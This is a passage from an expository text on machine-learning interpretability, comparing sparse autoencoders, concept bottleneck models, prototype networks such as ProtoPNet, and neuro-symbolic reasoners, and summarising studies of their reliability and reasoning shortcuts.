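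Clustering assigns each photograph only one direction, the centre of its group, so a photograph of a green bird in the rain has to go with either the green birds or the rainy scenes. Matrix factorisation can represent the photograph as a mixture of both. One version requires the directions to be perpendicular, and another requires all weights and directions to be nonnegative, so that each photograph is a sum of parts with nothing subtracted.

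Sparse autoencoders are now the most prominent of these methods, especially for language models. They address the problem that many individual neurons become active for several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder is designed to recover these directions by using many more features than the layer has neurons while allowing only a few to be active at once.

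Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the standard form. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes feature values z and the decoder rebuilds the vector:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here σ sets small values to zero. Some versions use a learned threshold for each feature, and others keep only the k largest values. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where the first term is the reconstruction error and ‖z‖₀ counts the active features. Each row of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature. In one of the sparse autoencoders that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, about 114 of 131,000 features are active at a time.

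The penalty on active features can favour a composed concept over its parts. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) for "red", (0, 1) for "wing" and (0.6, 0.8) for "red wing". The activation vector (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 times "red" plus 1.6 times "wing", and also 2 times "red wing". Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a lower penalty because it uses one feature instead of two. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that, in practice, larger sparse autoencoders may learn narrower, composed concepts because this reduces the number of active features, as well as adding concepts that smaller ones missed. The set of concepts found in a network therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

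Rocchi and colleagues note that small changes in sparsity, starting values or training schedule can produce very different dictionaries with similar reconstruction errors. Some researchers have derived sparse autoencoders as a kind of topic model, in which the number of topics is a similar choice.

The features come without names, so developers have to add them. With CLIP activations, a program can compare each feature's direction with the text embeddings of, say, 20,000 common English words and use the closest word as the name. A developer can then train a classifier on the named features, which gives a bottleneck model whose concepts came from the data. For features from a language model, the usual method is to show another language model some texts that activate a feature and have it write a description.

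Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled data instead. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users add tags such as "baseball" to their posts, and treated every feature as a possible detector for every tag. A feature matches a tag if it is active on most posts with the tag and few without it. If a feature is active on only some of the baseball posts but almost never elsewhere, it probably represents something narrower, such as a particular league.

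Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model's text by manually setting features named in this way, and the features worked much better than earlier reports suggested. This suggests that the machine-written names were part of the earlier problem. But Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the strength separately for each feature and kept only features likely to affect the output, so better names can't account for all of the improvement. Caution is also warranted because, as Rocchi and colleagues point out, even random dictionaries can score well on automatic tests of interpretability.

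### Concept cones

Rocchi and colleagues argue that bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders share the same geometry, even though people choose the concepts in a bottleneck and an algorithm finds them in a sparse autoencoder. Both learn a set of directions in activation space and combine them with non-negative weights. The weights are concept values between 0 and 1 in a bottleneck, and feature values in a sparse autoencoder.

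All the points that such combinations can reach form a cone. For directions d₁, …, d_m, it is

C = {α₁d₁ + … + α_m d_m : every αᵢ ≥ 0}.

With two directions in a plane, the cone is the wedge between them. The methods differ in how they select the cone. A bottleneck's directions must match human labels and help predict the output, whereas a sparse autoencoder's must rebuild the activations from a few features.

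This gives a way to test a sparse autoencoder: if it has found the concepts people care about, a few of its features should combine to give each of the bottleneck's directions. Rocchi and colleagues use several measures of overlap:

- Coverage is the share of the bottleneck directions' squared length that nonnegative, sparse combinations of the autoencoder's directions can reproduce.
- Alignment finds the best-matching bottleneck concept for each feature, once by comparing directions and once by comparing which pictures activate them, and averages the correlations.
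- R² measures how well a linear formula can predict all the concept values from all the feature values. A value of 1 is perfect.
- F1 takes the 20 most active features for each picture, translates each into its best-matching concept and compares the result with the picture's top 20 concepts.

A set of directions can completely cover another direction even if none of them points the same way. For example, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) add up to (1, 0) when each is multiplied by 0.625, but neither points in that direction.

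Rocchi and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on three image encoders and compared them with random, untrained ones. In each cell, the trained value comes first and the random one second.

| Encoder and pictures | Coverage | R² | F1 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.25 / 0.65 | 0.96 / 0.85 | 0.09 / 0.06 | 0.08 / 0.06 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.32 | 0.14 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.10 |
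| ViT, birds | 0.20 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.13 / 0.07 | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.01 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.13 |
| DINOv2, birds | 0.14 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.13 / 0.10 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.15 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.16 |

The random dictionaries have higher coverage than the trained ones in every case. Rocchi and colleagues explain that random directions are more spread out, so their cone covers more of the space without representing anything in particular. In a direct comparison, random cones covered 51 to 63% of the trained directions, while trained cones covered only 10 to 45% of the random ones. Coverage alone is therefore nearly useless as a sign that a dictionary's directions are meaningful.

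Training improves the other measures, most clearly on ImageNet. On birds, even a random dictionary reaches an R² of 0.71 to 0.85, so a high R² there is weak evidence. Some of the larger dictionaries reach 1.00 on birds, which may have more to do with fitting thousands of features to only 11,788 photographs than with finding the right concepts.

The high R² and low F1 indicate that the features jointly contain much of the information in the human concepts, but that single features rarely correspond to single concepts. In a test on photographs of huskies and wolves, also, only a small number of features closely resembled any given human concept.

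The design of the autoencoder also matters. For ResNet-50 on birds, coverage was 0.73 for a plain sparse autoencoder and 0.25 for one that keeps only the k largest values. Allowing more active features raised coverage but made individual directions less like the human ones. Rocchi and colleagues recommend about twice as many features as neurons, saying that coverage levels off beyond that. Their figures for ResNet-50 on birds don't really support this, since coverage rises from 0.23 at twice the size to 0.61 at four times and 0.79 at eight times.

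The directions are also hard to compare because a bottleneck uses its direction to read a concept from the activations, while a sparse autoencoder uses its decoder direction to rebuild them. Jørgensen and Hansen take features from the decoder because a good reading direction may reflect more than the signal of interest. Some of the mismatch between the two cones could come from this difference rather than from different concepts.

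### Detecting known concepts with probes and with sparse autoencoders

If a sparse autoencoder has isolated a network's concepts, its features should be good at detecting them. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They recorded the language model Gemma 2's activations on the texts. For the sparse-autoencoder probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between "yes" and "no" texts, and trained a linear classifier on those. They compared this probe with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including an ordinary linear probe.

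The comparison simulates a practitioner who tries several methods for each task, picks the one that does best on validation data and uses it on new texts. If sparse-autoencoder probes are useful, adding them to the options should improve performance. With plenty of data, the practitioner would have picked them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them would have slightly lowered average performance.

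Kantamneni and colleagues expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage under harder conditions, where a small set of meaningful features might keep a probe from learning accidental patterns in the data. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. Sparse autoencoders had no meaningful advantage on average under any of these conditions. An ordinary linear probe also performed better when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example when they were in another language.

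The features' descriptions help to explain some of the probe's failures. In a task that involved spotting the phrase "living room", for example, one of the top eight features was described as representing objects and materials related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature with the most relevant description improved the results on texts in other languages. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without a sparse autoencoder could provide many of the same insights.

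Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different design. They took 500 concepts at a time from the machine-written descriptions of an existing set of sparse-autoencoder features, and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. The test included hard cases, in which a related word appeared in another sense. Difference-in-means was among the best detectors, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

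That comparison has a weakness, because a feature with a wrong description would fail even if it detected something else perfectly, while the supervised methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept. But wrong descriptions can't fully explain why the features did worse. Kantamneni and colleagues chose features by their behaviour on labelled data, whatever their descriptions, and the features still performed worse.

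Results for images are less direct. *SPARC* (2025) looks for the single best feature for each of 432 labels, such as object names, in a standard image collection. The average loss was 0.54 for features from CLIP's image encoder, compared with 0.69 for a detector that always answers "50%". The features carry some information about the labels, but few of them can be reliable detectors on their own.

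Both language-model comparisons date from early 2025. Jørgensen and Hansen's more favourable results concern steering, so they don't overturn the findings on detection. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) still describes the value of sparse autoencoders as debated. In its own tests, features matched known concepts better when an extra loss tied them to those concepts than when training was unsupervised, as one would expect.

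When someone can already name a concept and give examples of it, a linear probe or difference-in-means is a better choice than a sparse autoencoder on current evidence, and takes less compute. Sparse autoencoders make more sense when nobody knows yet what to look for. An analyst might use one to notice an unexpected pattern, then collect examples of it and train a probe to detect it.

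## Telling concepts from prototypes

Concepts and prototypes are easy to confuse because both can pick out the same red wing. The difference is easiest to see in ProtoPNet, Chen and colleagues' bird classifier, which most later prototype networks build on.

### How ProtoPNet scores a photograph

At each of the 49 positions in its 7-by-7 grid, ProtoPNet's encoder produces a patch embedding, a list of, say, 128 numbers that represents the part of the photograph around that position. A prototype is also a list of 128 numbers, so the network can calculate the squared distance d² between the prototype and each patch. It then converts the distance into a similarity score:

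s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001 and natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Squared distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |

The score falls steeply as the distance increases from zero, so only close matches get high values. The clay-colored sparrow's scores of 3.954 and 1.447 correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

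For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. A final linear layer combines these highest scores into a total for each species. In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 against a prototype of its wing. If both weights were 1, these two matches would add 10.891 to the species' total.

Training has three stages:

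1. The encoder and the prototypes learn together while the final layer stays fixed. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species.
2. Each prototype moves to the nearest patch embedding from a training photograph of its own species. This step, called projection, is what allows the network to show the prototype as a picture.
3. The final layer learns new weights while everything else stays fixed. A penalty pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "it looks like a crow, so it isn't a woodpecker".

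The loss in the first stage combines the classification error with two other terms. The cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a photograph and any prototype of its own species, averaged over all photographs. The separation cost is the same average for prototypes of other species, with a minus sign. If these distances are 0.02 and 0.31 for a photograph of a cardinal, it contributes 0.02 to the cluster cost and −0.31 to the separation cost. Training lowers both costs, which moves the photograph's patches towards cardinal prototypes and away from those of other species.

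Projection could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only slightly and the winning species has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per species, the required lead is about 14 to 16 points, so the guarantee covers only very confident predictions.

The design reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks built on the same six encoders. On the bird photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate, and it was more accurate with two of the encoders.

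### Instances and properties

A prototype is an example that doesn't indicate which of its properties matter. If the prototype is a red wing, for instance, the relevant property could be its colour, shape or texture. A concept names the property, but the name doesn't show which inputs the model will score highly for it. A score of 0.9 for "red wing" doesn't tell us whether an orange wing would also score highly.

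*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes concepts, which people specify explicitly, usually in words, from prototypes, which a network derives implicitly from its training data.

The picture of a prototype may also mislead. ProtoPNet displays the smallest rectangle that encloses the most strongly activated 5% of the image, and this rectangle often includes other parts of the image. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on prototype networks, shows prototypes from a house-price model whose large patches cover several elements of a neighbourhood, so a viewer cannot tell which of them drove the prediction. In another case, the activations were on the background, but the rectangle included part of the object. *On the Interpretability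 of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) therefore outlines the activated area itself.

Nauta and colleagues tried to identify which property each ProtoPNet prototype represents, using a method that explains the prototypes after training. This helps with the ambiguity, but ProtoPNet's main attraction was that it didn't need post-hoc explanations.

### Testing "this looks like that"

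Chen and colleagues infer from a high score that the photograph contains something similar to what the prototype represents. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) point out in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that this inference requires the network to rate two patches as similar if and only if a person would.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether patches that a ProtoPNet scores as similar also look similar to people. They trained three ProtoPNets with different encoders and added noise to parts of correctly classified bird photographs. The noise changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to see. They calculated it to weaken a prototype's match in the right place and strengthen it somewhere else. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph, but after the noise was added, it matched the bird's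 stomach with an even higher score. All the altered photographs were still classified correctly.

The other experiment used JPEG compression, which saves space by discarding image detail and leaves faint artefacts. Hoffmann and colleagues trained new networks on photographs of 200 species, after heavily compressing those of 100 species chosen at random. They then tested the networks on compressed and original versions of photographs of those 100 species. Similarity to the best-matching prototype was much lower for the originals, although people can barely tell the two versions apart. Accuracy was also lower, which suggests that the networks were using the artefacts to identify species, even though the explanations only showed parts of birds.

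The JPEG result is the more worrying of the two because image quality can differ by accident, for example when hospitals use different scanners. The other result depends on deliberately calculated noise, which researchers already knew could fool neural networks. A concept detector could learn the same artefacts, so the weakness is not unique to prototypes. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made ProtoPNet more robust, but reduced its accuracy.

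Sinhamahapatra and colleagues tested more ordinary cases by showing 15 people prototypes for ten classes of everyday photographs, such as snowmobiles. The participants found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes "totally useful" for identifying the class, and 20% of those from ProtoTree, a decision tree that branches on whether any part of the photograph resembles a given prototype.

These percentages probably make the prototypes look worse than they are, because "totally useful" is a strict standard. When participants guessed the class from its prototypes, they were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree. ProtoTree scored lower partly because the prototypes near the top of its tree help to sort many classes and need not resemble any one of them.

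Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also trained ProtoPNet on artificial images in which each of three classes had two shapes that appeared in no other class. They expected one prototype per shape, but both prototypes for a class showed the same shape. One shape was enough to identify the class, so the network could classify the images without learning the other. A person listing the concepts in these images would have included both shapes.

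Davoodi and colleagues ran a larger study in which crowd workers evaluated six prototype networks on three sets of photographs. The workers judged whether a prototype showed a relevant part of its subject, and whether it was conceptually similar to the patch it matched in a new photograph. They also had to guess the network's decision from its explanation. The table gives results for four of the networks. TesNet is a variant that keeps the prototypes of each class perpendicular to one another, and ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes.

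| Network | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar | Decisions guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

The main problem is matching prototypes to inputs. People accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototype pictures but rejected more than half of its matches, and no other network did better. Someone who named a prototype from its picture would therefore often be wrong about which inputs activate it.

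The high scores for guessing decisions are less informative, because the workers could have added up the evidence without looking at the pictures. For each of the ten most active prototypes, they saw a confidence level and a number for the species it supported. Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which those ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision. Only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds met this condition.

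### Later designs and evaluations

Some later designs change how the network learns or selects its prototypes. ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the photograph from its highest similarity, so a prototype that matches sky everywhere in it scores close to zero. PIP-Net uses each channel of its encoder's output as a prototype, rather than separate prototype vectors, and training pushes the network to assign each patch to a single channel. Training also pushes it to assign two altered versions of the same patch to the same prototype, which encourages it to ignore superficial changes.

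Other methods try to make clearer which property of a prototype matters. ProtoPool-Concepts illustrates a prototype with several patches instead of one. If the patches show red wings, red heads and red tails, a viewer may conclude that the relevant property is colour. Elhadri and colleagues object that the viewer still has to work out the concept. LucidPPN separates the contribution of colour, but not of shape or texture.

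Some prototypes don't correspond to a single property. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) shows a PIP-Net prototype that responds to both throats and heads of different colours. Its method lets a user split such a prototype by sorting some of its patches into two groups. The program copies the part of the network that computes the prototype, then trains the original on one group and the copy on the other. The paper reports that this makes prototypes more consistent without reducing accuracy. Sorting patches by a shared property is close to labelling a concept, even though the user doesn't have to name the groups.

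*Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) addresses the problem of repeated prototypes. In one example from the paper, six of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes for a species showed nearly identical wing patterns. Lin and Wright's network gives each prototype for a species its own attention head, a component that learns to combine information from different parts of the image. An additional loss discourages prototypes from responding to the background.

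Lin and Wright measure the results with two scores. Coverage is high if most prototypes fall on labelled body parts and most parts have a prototype. Diversity is high if prototypes are spread evenly over the parts and overlap little. Their network raised coverage from ProtoPNet's 0.443 to 0.596 and diversity from 0.152 to 0.427, while accuracy rose from 76.1% to 81.7%. But both scores measure only location, so a prototype that always falls on the wing counts as a wing prototype whether it responds to the wing's colour, its texture or a compression artefact.

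*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) assembles 22 measures that cover more of these problems. One group tests the highlighted area by adding noise everywhere outside it. If the area includes everything the prototype responds to, the prototype's score should hardly change. Another group alters the whole photograph slightly, with noise, blur, mild JPEG compression and changes to brightness and colour, and records how much the prototype scores change. This provides a routine test for the problem Hoffmann and colleagues raised. Such measures can show that a prototype is unstable, but people still have to judge whether its matches make sense.

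In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) asked people with relevant training to make that judgement. They worked with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Their method first learns 1,000 recurring patterns from unlabelled recordings. It then assigns some of them to diagnoses, based on how strongly they distinguish recordings with the diagnosis from those without it, and projects each one onto a real recording. For comparison, they trained a prototype network directly on the diagnoses, as ProtoPNet does with species.

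Seven final-year medical students rated both networks' explanations for 20 cases without knowing which network had produced them. They rated 91.4% of the prototypes learned without labels as good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4% of those learned from labels. They found 82.9% and 67.9% of the matches convincing, respectively. On both questions, all seven students favoured the method that learns prototypes without labels, so each difference had a p-value of 0.0156, the smallest this test can give with seven people.

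The network with the less convincing prototypes was more accurate. Its average AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random recording with a condition above one without it, was 0.900, compared with 0.881 for the other network. Training for accuracy may therefore favour patterns that separate the diagnoses well but are poor examples of them. However, the study was small and used only cases that both networks got right, so it doesn't show whether the explanations would help a doctor notice a mistake.

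### Using prototypes to define concepts

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* combines the two kinds of unit, so that prototypes serve as evidence for named concepts. The model works in the order

image parts → prototypes → concepts → output

and goes through these steps:

1. A segmentation network, which finds regions in an image, divides the photograph into parts. For a face, these are the skin, hair, lips and nose.
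2. The encoder turns each part into an embedding and compares it with every prototype. The model converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1.
3. Each prototype has a probability for every concept. The model averages these probabilities using the shares as weights, then rounds each result to yes or no.
4. A final network computes the output from the yes/no values alone.

Suppose an image part has shares of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 for three prototypes, whose probabilities for "red" are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.02. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.94, so the model records the part as red.

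People name the concepts and label the training images with them, as in an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Training rewards the model for choosing prototypes that have the right concepts and look like the relevant part of the image.

The model's main advantage is its concept alignment table, which matches prototypes with pictures and concepts. One row might show a patch of hair with the concepts "bangs", "blond hair" and "wavy hair", and another might show a small metal sphere with "small", "cyan", "sphere" and "metal". A person can check whether the concepts in each row fit the picture.

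Reading the table by concept gives each concept a definition. If only the prototypes with pictures x₁ and x₂ have the concept "red", then

red is active ⟺ (looks like x₁) ∨ (looks like x₂)

where ⟺ means "if and only if" and ∨ means "or". Several pictures can reveal more than one. In the model trained on faces, the prototypes for "brown hair" have different hairstyles, which suggests that the style doesn't matter. A single stored patch of brown hair could not have shown this.

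Two steps help keep the pictures faithful to the prototypes. The model turns each prototype into a picture and then computes the prototype's embedding from that picture, so the embedding can't contain information that isn't in the picture. Halfway through training, the model also replaces each prototype with the most similar part of a real training image.

But the definition of "red" still depends on what "looks like" means, which a learned encoder determines. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments concern this step. A compression artefact is part of the picture even if nobody can see it, so an embedding computed from the picture can still reflect it. The table lets people check which concepts go with which pictures, but not whether the encoder will match new images to those pictures as a person would. The evidence that people can use the table consists of example rows, not a user study.

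The table below compares the model with an ordinary concept bottleneck model and a network that predicts the output directly. The digit task is to add two coloured handwritten digits. The face task is to predict whether the person is labelled "young", "attractive" and "male". Concept accuracy is balanced, giving equal weight to cases where a concept is present and cases where it is absent.

| Model | Digits: concepts / output | Faces: concepts / output | Birds: concepts / output |
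|---|---|---|---|
| Direct network | – / 99.2% | – / 84.7% | – / 64.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 99.2% / 99.6% | 81.3% / 84.0% | 89.9% / 63.6% |
| Prototype-grounded | 99.2% / 99.7% | 78.5% / 83.0% | 90.0% / 63.4% |

Using prototypes reduced concept accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on faces, but barely reduced it on digits and birds. Adding more prototypes improved accuracy in a test on images of simple objects, but it also gives people a longer table to check. The models in the comparison used 30 prototypes for digits, 120 for faces and 350 for birds.

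The bird result barely tests the model's main intended benefit, because the model treated each whole photograph as one part and compared embeddings from another network instead of images. A prototype of a whole bird can't show which part of the bird the model identifies as a red wing.

### Correcting the model through its prototypes

The alignment table also lets people change the model. They can correct a prototype's concepts, remove a prototype that shows something irrelevant or add a new one from a picture. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models* tests correction and removal on images of digits. Before training, 30% of the 3s were labelled "1" and 30% of the 4s were labelled "8", so some prototypes were paired with the wrong digit. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%. Correcting their concepts instead raised it from 92.8%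 to 97.8%. Errors would probably be much harder to find in medical images than in pictures of digits, which anyone can recognise.

A person can also correct a single prediction. They can overrule the choice of prototype, for instance by telling the model that an image part doesn't resemble a certain prototype at all. They can also correct a concept and have the model exclude every prototype that conflicts with the correction. If a birdwatcher changes "red wing" to "no", the model excludes all prototypes with red wings, which may change the other concepts too.

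Linking the concepts this way worked best on birds, whose traits often occur together. It made corrections much more effective than in an ordinary bottleneck model. On faces, whose traits are less closely related, correcting each concept separately worked better. Linking can also do harm, because correcting one concept may change others that were already right.

### Where the boundary lies

The hybrid model uses both concepts and prototypes but keeps them distinct. A prototype can have several concepts, as the patch of hair does, and a concept can have several prototypes, so a prototype is not simply a picture of a concept. The model would still sort image parts by resemblance without the concept labels, but nothing would determine which property each prototype stood for. Removing the prototypes would leave an ordinary bottleneck model, which has named concepts but no pictures of what the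 model associates with each name.

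## Telling concepts from the symbols of a reasoning system

Symbols are even easier to mistake for concepts than prototypes are, because symbols and concepts both have names. The concept "red light" and the symbol red_light may even get their values from the same neural network. They differ in what the system does with those values and in how the name gets its meaning.

### Symbols in classical AI

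In classical symbolic AI, a programmer writes down facts and rules, and a program derives further facts from them. A rule for a self-driving car might be:

red_light ∨ pedestrian → stop

where ∨ means "or". If someone enters red_light as a fact, the program concludes stop. This conclusion can then feed into other rules, and a program can also check general claims, such as that the car never drives on while pedestrian is true.

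In a symbolic reasoning system, the programmer stipulates what each symbol means. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that adds two digits. The programmer would probably introduce ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right, then write the rules as if every symbol's name matched its meaning. That works as long as people also enter the facts. But if a neural network supplies them, it may use the first ten symbols for the right digit and the other ten for the left, and the sums will still be correct.

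In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the underlying difficulty as the symbol grounding problem. Knab and colleagues summarize it as the question of how symbols come to refer to things in the world rather than just to other symbols. Rules can narrow down what a symbol might refer to, but often not to a single thing. In the driving rule, red_light and pedestrian play the same role, so the rule doesn't determine which of them refers to people.

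Concept bottleneck models face this problem too, and Knab and colleagues doubt that they fully solve it, because their grounding often amounts to attaching labels. Still, thousands of photographs labelled "red light" are much better evidence of what the name means than a rule is, and neuro-symbolic systems usually lack such labels.

### From a photograph to a conclusion

Marconato and colleagues illustrate neuro-symbolic inference with a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashboard-camera images in which the system has to decide what the car may do. In the most common design, the calculation has three steps:

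1. A neural network gives each symbol a probability, such as 0.9 for red_light and 0.2 for pedestrian.
2. The reasoner works out the probability of every combination of true and false symbols. If the symbols are independent, it multiplies their probabilities.
3. For each possible action, the reasoner adds up the probabilities of the combinations that lead to it under the rules.

| red_light | pedestrian | Probability | Action |
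|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| false | false | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The system therefore gives "stop" a probability of 0.92. In general, for an input x, an action y and rules K,

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x)

where the sum runs over every combination c that leads to y under K.

Training usually needs only the correct action for each photograph. If the car should have stopped, training adjusts the network to push 0.92 closer to 1. However, a network that gave red_light 0.2 and pedestrian 0.9 would also produce 0.92, so this kind of training does not favor the right reading over the wrong one.

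The sum can get very long, since 20 true-or-false symbols have more than a million combinations. DeepProbLog, probably the best-known system of this kind, rewrites the rules into a more compact form that often makes the sum manageable.

Semantic Loss uses the rules only during training, as a penalty, so its later predictions may break them. Abductive Learning looks for the combination of symbols that would justify the correct action under the rules and is closest to what the network predicted, then trains the network on those symbols as if they were human labels.

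Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which 0.9 is a degree of truth rather than a probability. If "red" has the value 0.9, then "red and not red" scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in the version of fuzzy logic that multiplies values for "and". This makes some sense for a light that is partly red. In probability, the same statement scores 0 because it is impossible. A developer choosing between the two therefore has to decide whether a middling value means doubt or partial presence. It is often unclear which of these a concept score means.

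### Constrained reasoners or different aims

Knab and colleagues describe a bottleneck as structurally a constrained neuro-symbolic system. Its concept layer is the interface between perception and reasoning, and its predictor is a very simple reasoner.

But people build the two for different purposes. Bottlenecks are mainly meant to let people read and correct a model's intermediate values. Neuro-symbolic researchers also want formal guarantees and systematic generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts. To get these, they use logical rules, generated programs and formal verification, and accept more complicated training and a greater risk that the network's output won't match the symbols the reasoner takes as input.

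The difference in purpose affects how the two handle mistakes. Koh and colleagues' bird classifier adds up weighted evidence from 112 attributes, so the other attributes can outweigh one wrong value. A rule that requires both a red wing and a black body fails if the network misses either. But it is easier to prove properties of the rule than of a classifier with 112 weights per species.

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes neuro-symbolic models and concept bottlenecks with the same mathematics. Each has a concept extractor (g in a bottleneck) and an inference layer (f). In many neuro-symbolic systems, people write the inference layer as rules, and the extractor has to learn its concepts without labels. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck instead learns its inference layer from data and trains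 its extractor on concept labels that people supply.

Knowing whether people labelled a system's concepts or supplied only rules is more useful for judging the system than knowing what its developers call it. Where people labelled the concepts, those labels are the main evidence that the names are right. With only rules, the names are right only to the extent that the rules and the training data rule out other readings.

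### Learning the rules as well

Some models learn logical rules over concepts, which puts them between concept-based interpretability and symbolic AI. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) presents one called the Deep Concept Reasoner. It represents each concept both as a truth value between 0 and 1 and as an embedding, a list of numbers that holds more information but that people can't interpret.

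The model uses the embeddings to write a rule and the truth values to apply it. For each class, one small network decides whether a concept is relevant, and another decides whether it should appear as it is or with a "not". Given the concepts "soft", "round" and "yellow", the model might produce

banana ⟺ ¬round ∧ yellow

where ¬ means "not". "Soft" doesn't appear because bananas can be soft or hard. In the version of fuzzy logic that Barbiero and colleagues use, "not" subtracts a value from 1 and "and" takes the smaller of two values. An object with 0.2 for "round" and 0.9 for "yellow" therefore scores min(0.8, 0.9) = 0.8 for "banana".

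The program can also use the rule to find what would change the answer. It reverses the concepts' truth values one at a time, starting with the most relevant concept, until the prediction changes. Barbiero and colleagues report up to 25% better performance than earlier interpretable concept-based models on difficult benchmarks. They also found rules that matched the known correct ones, even in tests without concept labels.

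A person can check how a prediction follows from a rule, but not why the model produced that rule for that input, because the networks that select the rule's terms work on the unreadable embeddings. The model may produce a different rule for each input, so to get an overview of a class, Barbiero and colleagues collect the rules from all its training examples and join them with "or".

### Counting reasoning shortcuts

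A neuro-symbolic system can make correct predictions that follow its rules while assigning the wrong meanings to its symbols, which is called a reasoning shortcut. The driving rule is simple enough that one can count all of its reasoning shortcuts.

There are four possible situations: only a red light, only a pedestrian, both, or neither. Suppose the network always classifies a given situation the same way, but not necessarily correctly. It can classify each situation as any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible maps from true to learned concepts.

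Most of these maps would cause wrong actions. To get every action right, the network has to read "neither" correctly, because no other reading leads to "go". But it can read each of the other three situations as any of those three, since they all lead to "stop". That leaves

1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

maps. One is correct, and the other 26 are shortcuts.

One shortcut swaps the two concepts, so the network reports a pedestrian when the light is red and a red light when there is a pedestrian. Its actions are 100% accurate. If the four situations are equally common, its concept values are 50% accurate, because it gets both values right for "neither" and "both" and both wrong for the other two. Another shortcut reports only a red light in every situation where the car should stop. This makes 62.5% of the concept values correct, although the network never reports a pedestrian.

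The number of shortcuts grows quickly as more combinations of concepts lead to the same label. According to Marconato and colleagues, a label with M such combinations multiplies the number of maps by Mᴹ. If the car also has to stop at stop signs, seven combinations lead to "stop", and 7⁷ = 823,543 maps give the right action every time. More photographs wouldn't reduce this number, since the count already assumes that the training data include every combination.

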